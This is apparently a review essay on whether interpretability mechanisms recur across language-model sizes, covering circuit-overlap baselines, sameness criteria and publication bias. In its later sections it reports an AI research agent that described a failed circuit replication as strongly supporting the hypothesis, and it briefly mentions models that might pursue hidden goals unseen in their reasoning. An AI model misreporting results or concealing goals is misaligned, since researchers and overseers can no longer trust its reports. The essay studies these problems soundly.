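| Entity binding | 101 | 28 |
| IOI | 21 | 3 |

The simplest task has the best result, as expected under the truncation argument. But IOI has the worst, and few people would call it harder than entity binding. The variants may also differ more from each other in some tasks than in others.

The composed-task study, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked at separate models, all with about 1 billion active parameters. Besides IOI and greater-than, it used successor sequences (Monday, Tuesday, ...) and variable binding (who lives in which city). For each task it selected groups of heads by what they attend to, ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. The table gives the leading group in each model and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when it was ablated:

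| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific heads, −69 | No group did much damage | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Task-specific heads, −38 | Task-specific heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific heads (revised selection), −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

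The paper concludes that no two of the twelve combinations share the same leading group with a comparable effect. This is a little too strong, since previous-token heads lead on variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. Some entries are also weakly supported. In OLMo, ablating random heads from the same layer cut successor accuracy by 58 points on average, so much of the 81-point drop may be general damage. Pythia's accuracy on variable binding was only 49% before ablation, and ablating the heads first selected for that task raised it to 86%, so the study revised its selection.

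The IOI results are clearer, and they show that models can solve a familiar, fairly simple task in different ways. But the three models differ in architecture or training data, not size, so we can't infer from them how often mechanisms persist as models grow.

Counting solutions may be the wrong approach, because a task could have thousands of solutions and still show a high persistence rate if training nearly always led to the same one. A better test would compare how often independently trained models learn the same solution on simple tasks and on complex ones. None of these studies made this comparison with an agreed measure of complexity.

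### Whether complex mechanisms recur less often

The most direct evidence would be persistence rates for simple and complex mechanisms in the same pair of models. Only a few cases come close to this, and their results don't all agree.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which become more important as model size grows. They speculate that function-vector heads do something more complex than induction. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear about 1,000 steps into training and function-vector heads at around 16,000, usually in slightly deeper layers. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, but the researchers never saw the reverse.

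The researchers also tested whether the function vectors work. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the model could no longer learn the task from them, then added the vector for that task to the model's activity. This restored most of the lost accuracy in 11 of 12 models, all except Pythia-2.8B. So the mechanism that seems more complex recurs at nearly every size, which counts against the truncation argument.

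The history of the question supports the argument. Earlier researchers worked mainly on small models because these are easier to analyse, and the 70M model shows little sign that function-vector heads will matter much more at larger sizes. But the earlier work also used a different measure of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt think this difference explains more of the disagreement than model size does.

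Venkatesh's factual recall experiment compares a truncated set of facts with a full one in the same models. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating any single layer's heads did at most 30% of the possible damage on the facts that all sizes knew. On the larger set of facts that this model knew, ablating layer 16 alone eliminated recall. In the Qwen2.5 models, the choice of facts made no difference. This may be because the Qwen models share more of their knowledge. The facts that all three knew made up 70% of those the largest knew, compared with 24% in Pythia. But the families also differ in other ways, including prompt format, and the Qwen results are inconsistent, as noted earlier.

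Planning a rhyme is a more demanding case. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the first line of a couplet, often chooses the rhyming word before it starts the second line. They found features for candidate words at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, injecting the feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They tried a similar intervention at every position in one poem, and it worked only at the line break.

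In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce this in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all seven combinations of model and transcoder, the intervention again worked at only one position, so the curve had the same shape as in Claude. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and not at the line break. The effect was large enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the seven combinations.

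Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of runs with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end didn't change to match it. A search of all the active features found no concentration of rhyme-related ones at the line break, so the study recovered the causal curve without finding the features behind it.

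There are several possible reasons for this null result:

- **Size.** Claude 3.5 Haiku is, by Jacopin's estimate, 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grew with size in Qwen-3, but even the 14B model rarely shaped a line of verse to fit the coming rhyme.
- **Model family.** The open models differ from Claude in their training as well as their size. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed so rarely on one type of poem that Jacopin couldn't use it for the final test.
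- **Tools.** The open transcoders had between a tenth and a two-thousandth as many features as Anthropic's. Jacopin also had to look for features by the words they promote, which tends to find features that act just before a word appears.

The final test makes weak tools a less plausible explanation. It used ordinary activation patching on Gemma 2 2B, without a transcoder. Jacopin replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The model switched to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes a hidden plan at the line break unlikely in that model, but Jacopin didn't run this test on the other three models. It's also unclear whether a larger model from the same family would plan.

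Hanna and Ameisen describe a counterexample to the idea that only the simplest mechanisms persist across model sizes. They note that the circuits for multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines two facts to reach an answer, look similar in Gemma 2 2B and in Claude, a far larger model, though this is an informal comparison of circuits from two separate studies. The claim that complex mechanisms recur less often is plausible but unproven.

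### Counting mechanisms or weighting them by use

Someone could accept the truncation argument and still think it matters little, because simple mechanisms do most of the work. Suppose a small model has 100 mechanisms. Ten common ones account for 90% of its use and persist at a rate of 95%. The other 90 are rare, account for the remaining 10%, and persist at 30%. The persistence rate is then

counted by mechanism: (10 × 95% + 90 × 30%) / 100 = 36.5%

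weighted by use: 90% × 95% + 10% × 30% = 88.5%

These numbers are made up, but they show how far the two rates can differ. A study that tested only the common mechanisms would report 95%, close to the rate weighted by use but far from the rate by mechanism.

The rate by mechanism estimates the probability that a mechanism picked at random from the small model also exists in the larger model. This is useful to a researcher deciding whether to study small models at all. The rate weighted by use estimates the probability that the mechanism behind a random piece of the small model's everyday behaviour also exists in the larger model. This is more useful to someone who wants to explain typical outputs.

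Neither rate helps much if the concern is a particular rare behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen want to monitor planning because a model that plans internally might pursue hidden goals without revealing them in its written reasoning. For a behaviour like that, the relevant number in the example is the 30% of rare mechanisms that persist. Even if none of them did, the rate weighted by use would only fall from 88.5% to 85.5%.

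The reply also assumes that simple mechanisms are the common ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that whether a model learns to plan on a task depends on the task's complexity, its frequency, and how much it matters to the training loss. A task's complexity does not always match its frequency or its importance to the loss, and multiple-choice questions may be an example. How much a mechanism contributes can also change with model size. Induction heads contribute less to learning from examples in larger models, so weighting them by their contribution in a small model would overstate how much of a large model they explain.

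### Reporting persistence by complexity

Since no one knows how strongly persistence depends on complexity, a study shouldn't assume an answer. It can measure the relationship in four steps:

1. Before running any transfer tests, write down a rule for rating complexity.
2. Have people who don't know the transfer results apply it to every mechanism.
3. Report the persistence rate separately for each level (or stratum) of complexity, with the number of mechanisms tested.
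4. List the strata in which there were no tests.

Circuit size is a poor measure of complexity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits from five models. The correlation between circuit size and the share of connections classed as universal was 0.96 when the data from all the models were pooled, but averaged 0.01 within a single model, so the pooled figure came almost entirely from differences between models. A complexity rating based on circuit size would likewise depend as much on the model as on the mechanism. The size of the smallest model that can do the task is also unreliable, because it doesn't distinguish complex tasks from rare ones.

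A good starting point is to count the steps in the source mechanism, as its discoverers describe it, and to note whether the output is a single token or a longer text. Induction has two steps (find and copy), and IOI has three (detect, suppress and copy). People can divide a mechanism into steps in different ways, so two raters should count the steps separately and report how often they agree.

For the cases discussed so far, a rough version of the table might look like this:

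| Stratum | Tested across sizes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answer, two steps | Induction | Ablations in the largest models |
| One-token answer, three or more steps | IOI | Multiple choice, which only the largest Chinchilla could do |
| Choice that depends on a later word | "A" or "an" in Qwen-3 | Other model families |
| Long answers or many steps | None | The whole stratum |

Li and Subramani report such gaps well. They say that their tasks include no text generation or multi-step problems and that their models have at most 4 billion parameters, and they warn that the patterns may differ beyond those limits.

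An empty stratum also limits what a study can say about the overall rate. Let r be the persistence rate in the strata that researchers tested, and w the share of all mechanisms that fall in the empty ones. The overall rate must then lie between

(1 − w) × r and (1 − w) × r + w

If r is 95% and w is 40%, the overall rate could be from 57%, if none of the untested mechanisms persist, to 97%, if they all do. To estimate w, researchers would need to sample behaviours from ordinary text instead of taking them from published papers.

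## Checking what counted as the same mechanism

A persistence rate also depends on what researchers count as the same mechanism. A loose criterion raises the rate by matching mechanisms that have little in common, while a strict one lowers it by rejecting matches over differences that don't matter.

The problem can arise even within one model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* studied a name-mover head in GPT-2 small on two IOI sentence formats that differ in name order. The head had the same role in both but read completely different signals. It therefore counts as one mechanism or two, depending on whether a mechanism is defined by the head's role or by the signals it reads.

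### Five axes of correspondence

Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so mechanisms can't be matched across models by head number. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. He takes the idea from neuroscience, where researchers compare cell types across brains by function, timing and connections.

| Axis | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
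| Functional | The job | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | Where it is | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both |
| Relational | Which other components it works with | In both, an induction head uses what a previous-token head recorded |
| Configurational | Its geometry | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space in both |

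Trott regards a functional match as the minimum, and probably the only one strictly necessary. Matches on the other axes can strengthen a claim that two mechanisms are the same. Induction heads do well on four of the five axes: they appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and by definition they work with previous-token heads. In a large model, researchers still have to check that the previous-token head is present, because the usual test doesn't look for it.

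### Same timing, different place

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, or 36 models in all, at 16 points in training. Each model read ten English stories. For every head, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it:

score = (sum of the attention from each token to the previous token) / (n − 1)

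Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and the first token doesn't count because nothing precedes it.

The timing was very consistent across models. In each one, the highest score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. The larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and peaked higher. The heads' position varied much more. In Pythia-14M, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and across sizes their positions had little in common beyond a tendency towards the middle layers. Under a strict positional criterion, the mechanism would often not count as persisting between two 14M models that differ only in seed.

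Trott measured attention patterns and did not test whether the heads affect the models' predictions. He notes that a head must have the right attention pattern to perform this function, but that having the pattern doesn't prove it does. So the study shows that an attention pattern recurs across model sizes, but doesn't establish whether the same mechanism is present in each.

Similar timing is also weak evidence that heads in different-sized models are the same mechanism, because many kinds of head appear at about the same time. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits begin to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens of training. The training curves of different-sized models had an average correlation of 0.95, but the curves of two unrelated kinds of head might correlate almost as well.

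Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same contrast between timing and position for a more complex behaviour. They studied how models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of the word predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They also looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning (the cue).

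Across the nine seeds of Pythia-14M, performance improved at similar points in training, and attention to the cue changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

The researchers also analysed one Pythia-410M model in detail. Whether the mechanism persists from 14M to 410M depends on which of their results one uses:

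| Criterion | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some heads attend strongly to the cue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their attention grows as performance improves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location of the heads | Layer 3 of 6 | Mostly layers 1–4 of 24, some in 22–24 | No |
| Some heads still attend to the cue when its position or part of speech changes | No head passes both tests | Several do | No |
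| Removing the heads hurts performance | Clearly | Very slightly, and not in the best layer | Depends on the threshold |

Removing the heads had an effect about 30 times larger in the small model. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the removed heads were two of 24 in the small model but six of 384 in the larger one, which left the larger model with many more heads that could compensate. Still, this mechanism would have counted as persisting if the only criterion were similar attention patterns, but might not have if similar causal effects were also required.

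### Loose criteria and unrelated tasks

Many studies compare circuits by how many parts they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard overlap = (parts in both circuits) / (parts in at least one of them)

The overlap between two circuits is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no components. If two circuits have ten components each and share six, they contain 14 different components in total, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

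An overlap of 0.43 is hard to judge without a baseline, and Li and Subramani's results show that chance is far too low a baseline. If each of two circuits is a random tenth of a model's components, their expected overlap is about 0.05. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks in five models, including tasks as different as addition and school science questions. Within a model, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

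Much of this overlap came from parts that every task uses. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. When Li and Subramani compared two discovery methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), on the same task, the overlap was only 0.23. In these experiments, the circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

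Suppose a study matches up the components of two models and finds an overlap of 0.56 between their IOI circuits. If one model's IOI circuit overlaps just as much with the other's addition circuit, the overlap is not evidence of anything specific to IOI. The study therefore needs to report the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks in the same pair of models, using the same method and circuit size.

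Ablation tests need a similar control. Li and Subramani define a specificity gap for each task:

specificity gap = (drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average drop from ablating other tasks' circuits)

The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Parts of the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

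With EAP-IG circuits made of whole components, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. A comparison with random components would not have revealed this, because for most tasks ablating the circuit hurt performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and type. So if accuracy collapses when a researcher ablates a candidate circuit in a large model, this shows that the components matter, but a circuit for another task might have passed the same test.

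Switching to neurons solves this problem, but few of the same neurons recur from one prompt to the next. The switch also didn't work for every task, since ablating the neuron-level IOI circuit didn't change accuracy on that task.

Li and Subramani compared tasks within single models, so their results show how lenient these criteria can be but don't show how many published claims of persistence depend on them. They also point out that shared components don't necessarily indicate a flaw in the method. Models may reuse general-purpose machinery, and whether it persists is worth knowing, but a study should count it only once. If six tasks depend on the same core and that core reappears in a larger model, listing six persistent mechanisms inflates the rate of persistence.

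### Strict criteria and repeat runs

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how a strict criterion can make the opposite error, counting one mechanism as several. The model had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. It was given six words, then ten distractors, then the first five words again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers could therefore vary how common the words were without changing the task.

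They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections that barely affect the model's output. They ran it three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits differed more between bands than within them, and those for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. A reader could easily have concluded that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

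Several functional tests indicated that they don't:

- Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the models above 70M, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy.
- In the same models, the researchers swapped internal activity between runs on different bands. The output followed the swapped-in activity at least 94% of the time.

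The circuits also varied between runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run worked about as well on the data from another. Requiring the same connections would therefore count these circuits as different mechanisms, even though they came from the same model.

These results cover one simple task and compare circuits only within each model, so they don't directly show that the mechanism persists from 70M to 1.4B parameters. The researchers also had no example of mechanisms that really differed to test their method on. They tried a reversed version of the copying task, but the models scored 0% on it. They also tried a version without distractors, but the models used the same mechanism for it.

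Such tests can come back negative. In each of their three models, Rai and colleagues found pairs of IOI variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. This is much stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap between circuits. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap.

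The copying study also found that one way of evaluating circuits tends to overstate how well they work. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection, so information can flow along routes that aren't in the circuit. The study applied both to the core of connections shared by all five conditions. The core's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher under source-level evaluation by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. A study that tests whether a shared core is enough to do a task could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same core, depending on which evaluation it uses.

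Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary on more familiar tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. Using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. It was about 0.79 when they used fresh sets of prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

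Part of the variation comes from the models themselves. In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured the exact effect of each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and when they used a fast approximation instead, it often exceeded the mean. A circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out, so a small change in the connection's average score can change the circuit.

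Settings mattered even more. On greater-than, two circuits that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with different settings had an overlap of 0.086. On IOI, the lowest overlap with the reference circuit was 0.071. But the IOI circuits in this comparison were poor. They gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The greater-than result is more worrying, because those two circuits differed from the full model on only about 20% of prompts.

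Méloux and colleagues also found that the circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. Those models differ in more than size, but the copying study found the same trend within Pythia. In the 70M model, 68% to 73% of connections appeared in all three runs, compared with 21% to 27% in the 1.4B model. If the search for circuits gets noisier as models grow, overlap will fall with size even when the mechanism stays the same, and researchers studying persistence could mistake the noise for a real change.

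A study that uses overlap therefore needs a ceiling as well as a baseline. The ceiling is the overlap between repeat runs on the same model and task, and the baseline is the overlap between unrelated tasks. A simple way to combine them is

adjusted overlap = (observed − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose the baseline is 0.56, the ceiling is 0.80 and two models' circuits have an overlap of 0.62. The adjusted overlap is 0.06/0.24, or 25%, so the two circuits are only slightly more alike than circuits for unrelated tasks. If the ceiling were 0.64, the same overlap would give 75%. If the ceiling is no higher than the baseline, overlap can't distinguish a shared mechanism from an unrelated one, and the study needs another criterion.

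### Comparing models without describing the mechanism

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion that doesn't require matching components or even knowing what the mechanism is. Their measure, which they call congruity, is based on the idea that if two models use the same algorithm, one model should be as similar to the other as it is to an altered version of itself. It works as follows:

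1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Run the models and variants on the same prompts and record their internal activity.
3. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into another's, in both directions.
4. Check whether a version of the first model is closer to another version of itself or to a version of the second model. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat with new variants.

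Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of trials in which each model is closer to its own variant. Then

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two models are indistinguishable, both shares are about 50% and congruity is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, both shares are 100% and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They hard-coded six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Few other criteria of sameness have passed a test like this. Researchers still have to choose a threshold,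 because different ways of sorting could count as one mechanism with a cutoff of 0.4 but not with one of 0.6.

They then applied it to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. A score of 0.13 would result if each model were closer to its own variant in about 94% of trials. Tigges and colleagues tested what each head does and found that the IOI algorithm persists across sizes. The high congruity within Pythia supports that finding for Pythia models.

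This support is only partly independent. Sun and Toneva took the grouping of the models, and the circuits they left intact, from earlier papers, including the one by Tigges and colleagues. The Pythia models also share their training text and its order, which could make their internal activity similar even if they use different algorithms for IOI. One could check this by measuring congruity between the same models on a task they solve in different ways. Pythia-160M also had raised congruity with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and these two exceptions are unexplained.

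The low congruity score between families shows how much the criterion matters. The two families mostly differ by this measure, but both have name movers and S-inhibition heads, so a test for these types of head would find the same mechanism in GPT-2 small and Pythia.

Any criterion that first maps one model onto another becomes easier to satisfy as the mapping becomes more flexible. Sun and Toneva cite a result that, under mild assumptions, practically any network counts as carrying out any algorithm if all mappings are allowed. They use only linear transformations to compare activity. A good fit from a learned mapping, such as the one Shao and colleagues use to predict circuits, is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the same procedure does not produce a good fit when the mechanisms differ.

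### What a paper should state

Before counting a published claim that a mechanism is "the same" in two models, check whether the paper states the following:

1. **Axis.** Which of Trott's five kinds of correspondence does the claim concern, and what evidence is there for each?
2. **Parts.** Is the circuit made of heads and MLP blocks, neurons or connections, and is the evaluation edge-level or source-level?
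3. **Matching.** How did the researchers pair up components in models with different numbers of layers and heads? If they learned a mapping, how flexible was it?
4. **Threshold.** What score counted as the same, and did the researchers choose it before seeing the results?
5. **Causal test.** Did they intervene on the mechanism in the target model, or only observe its attention or activity there?
6. **Baseline.** What score do unrelated tasks get with the same models and method?
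7. **Ceiling.** What score do repeat runs on one model get, and two seeds of the same size? As a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts.
8. **Method and settings.** Were they the same for both models, and does the result hold with a second method?

A reader needs the first four items to know what persisted and the other four to judge how strong the evidence is. If a paper leaves out any of the first four, it is best to record the case as unclear and report the persistence rate as a range. For example, if 12 of 20 mechanisms persist, 3 don't and 5 are unclear, the rate is between 60% (12/20) and 85% (17/20).

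## Estimating how many failed transfers went unreported

Nobody appears to have measured publication bias in research on whether mechanisms persist across model sizes. Measuring it directly would require a list of every transfer test researchers ran, including those they never wrote up, and no one seems to keep such a list. Any estimate of the number of unreported failed transfers therefore has to rely on a formula, measurements from other fields, and a few signs of selective or overstated reporting in interpretability.

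### The file-drawer formula

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described what he called the file drawer problem, in which journals publish the studies that worked and the rest stay in researchers' drawers. In his extreme case, the journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95%, which found nothing, go unpublished.

For transfer tests, let π be the true persistence rate, a the chance that researchers report a success, and b the chance that they report a failure. Then

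share of reported tests that succeed = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Suppose half of all mechanisms persist, and researchers report 80% of their successes but only 20% of their failures. Out of 100 tests, 50 succeed and 50 fail, and researchers report 40 of the successes and 10 of the failures. The success rate among reported tests is therefore 40 out of 50, or 80%.

Usually the reader knows the observed share, s, and wants to know π. If k = a/b is how many times likelier researchers are to report a success than a failure, the formula becomes

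π = s / (s + (1 − s)k)

This is easier to calculate in odds, because the true odds are the observed odds divided by k. An observed persistence rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If k is 4, the true odds are 9 to 4, which is a persistence rate of 69%. If k is 10, they are 9 to 10, or 47%.

| Observed share of successes | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 57% | 50% | 29% |
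| 90% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 69% | 47% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 86% | 83% | 66% |

The first column covers the case where researchers are keener to report failures, which is less far-fetched than it sounds.

The estimated persistence rate depends only on the ratio of a, the share of successes that researchers report, to b, the share of failures they report. The number of missing failures depends on b itself. Suppose the literature contains 18 successes and two failures. If researchers report one failure in five, there were probably about ten failures, and eight of them are missing. If they report 80% of successes, there were 22 or 23 successes, so four or five of those are missing too.

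The formula does not work when nobody has reported a failure. The observed share is then 100%, and so is the corrected rate, however large k is. This is misleading when there are few tests. If the long-run share of successes among reported tests were only 74%, ten reported tests would still all be successes about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). With that share and a k of 4, the true persistence rate would be 42%.

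### What researchers have measured in other fields

Measuring a and b requires knowing about every study in some group before the results come in. A programme funded by the US National Science Foundation provides such a group. It runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals have passed peer review, and it keeps a record of each one. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed up 221 of these experiments to find out what happened to them.

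About 60% of the experiments with strong results had appeared in print, compared with about 20% of those with null results, so k was around 3. Most of the loss happened before any journal was involved, because the experimenters never wrote up about 65% of the null results but wrote up nearly all the strong ones. Of the 26 experimenters who gave Franco and colleagues detailed explanations, 15 said they had dropped the project because they thought a null result couldn't be published.

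Researchers can also publish a paper but leave out unfavorable results. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied this in work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. These methods are attractive mainly because they are fast, so the natural comparison is with a standard numerical solver.

A random sample of papers included 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. This share of positive results is unusually high compared with other sciences, but it could in principle be because nearly everything researchers try in this field works.

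The study compared two groups of papers. The first was 76 papers that all claimed their method was faster than a standard solver or needed less computation. The second was a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be much slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. In the first group, 80% of abstracts reported speed, compared with 8% in the second, where only 12% of papers mentioned speed anywhere. One might expect similar rates, since both groups reported how accurate their methods were.

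This gives a k of about 10 for mentioning a comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of reporting bias, not proof. Comparing the two groups assumes that researchers in the second group knew their method was slow. Some may have left speed out because they were studying something else.

Neither ratio applies directly to transfer tests, because some differences would make k larger and others would make it smaller. A survey experiment on a national sample takes planning and money, whereas scoring a model's heads for induction may take only an afternoon. Researchers can easily abandon such a small test, especially if they suspect a bug or a badly chosen prompt. This would make k larger.

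On the other hand, interpretability researchers often post informal results on forums, and a null transfer does less harm to a paper than a slow solver does. A circuit that explains GPT-2 small well still explains it if a larger model lacks the circuit. The author therefore has less reason to hide a failed transfer, although leaving the test out also weakens the paper less. Both 3 and 10 are reasonable values to try in the formula, but they aren't estimates of k for this field.

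### Overstated results in interpretability

There is some direct evidence on how interpretability researchers describe their results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They used a ladder of three kinds of evidence:

1. **Association.** A component's activity goes along with some behaviour.
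2. **Intervention.** Changing the component changes the behaviour.
3. **Counterfactual.** On a particular prompt, the behaviour would have been different without the component. The audit also put claims that a circuit is necessary or unique on this rung.

For example, a paper might use activation patching, an intervention, to find some heads that affect the output. If it then calls them "the circuit", readers may conclude that no other circuit could do the job, which patching can't establish. The audit recorded a gap whenever a reader could take the wording as a stronger claim than the method supports.

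It found a gap in 53.5% of the 185 claims it could score, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 63%. The rate fell to 47% when the researchers excused phrases that may just be conventional. The original rate was about 53% in both the abstracts and the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. One common pattern was to take a result from a single set of prompts and state it more generally, which is similar to the problem with claims that mechanisms persist across model sizes.

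One language model extracted and rated the claims, and seven (including the first) rated them again, with only moderate agreement (0.56, where 1 is perfect). People checked 43 claims and corrected 16% of them, mostly for where in the paper the claim appeared. The audit also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured loose wording in existing papers, which can't show how many null transfers are missing.

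A failure can also be published as a success. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning its code. They tried it on 30 pieces of work: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by an AI research agent, and ten repositories by human researchers.

In a replication of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent nevertheless reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating what it had learned about the original paper during training. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components, but the report still presented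 the circuit as important. Of the 30 pieces, 23% drew conclusions without enough justification.

Reporting a failed transfer as a success can distort the evidence more than leaving it unreported. In the earlier example, a reader found 40 successes and ten failures. If researchers had reported five of those failures as successes, the observed success rate would rise from 80% to 90%, even though the number of published tests stayed the same. Most of the outputs here came from one AI agent, so they don't show how often human researchers make this mistake. But the risk will matter more as agents do more routine replication, especially of famous mechanisms whose expected result they can state in advance.

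The checker was supposed to test whether each finding carried over to a new model, but for some models it only checked something general, such as whether the early layers play a similar role. The human experts didn't think this was enough. A loose automatic check could quickly add many weak successes to the literature.

### Where null transfers do appear

Some failed transfers are published, often in papers about something else. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives, in both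 GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

In their reproduction, Dotsinski and colleagues first found that GPT-2 small's top answer was right for only 5,179 of its 10,000 original prompts, although the model was supposed to know the fact in all of them. After they filtered the prompts again, the main findings held in both models. Two heads in GPT-2 small suppress the copied word. When Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of correct answers rose from 5% to 46%.

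The researchers then tried Llama 3.1 8B. They found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the head that favoured the false answer, or boosting the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of correct answers only from 15% to 22%.

The paper suggests that Llama's heads may be less specialised, or that the method may have missed the ones that matter. The method relied on the logit lens, which reads the activity in a middle layer as if it were the final output. Other work suggests that the logit lens is unreliable in larger models. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B is about as big as Pythia-6.9B, where the mechanism did appear.

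This paper might count as one successful reproduction in a tally of papers, but a tally of transfer tests would include a success in Pythia and an unclear result in Llama. Null results in extension sections are easy to miss because a search for failed replications may not find a paper that reports mostly successes.

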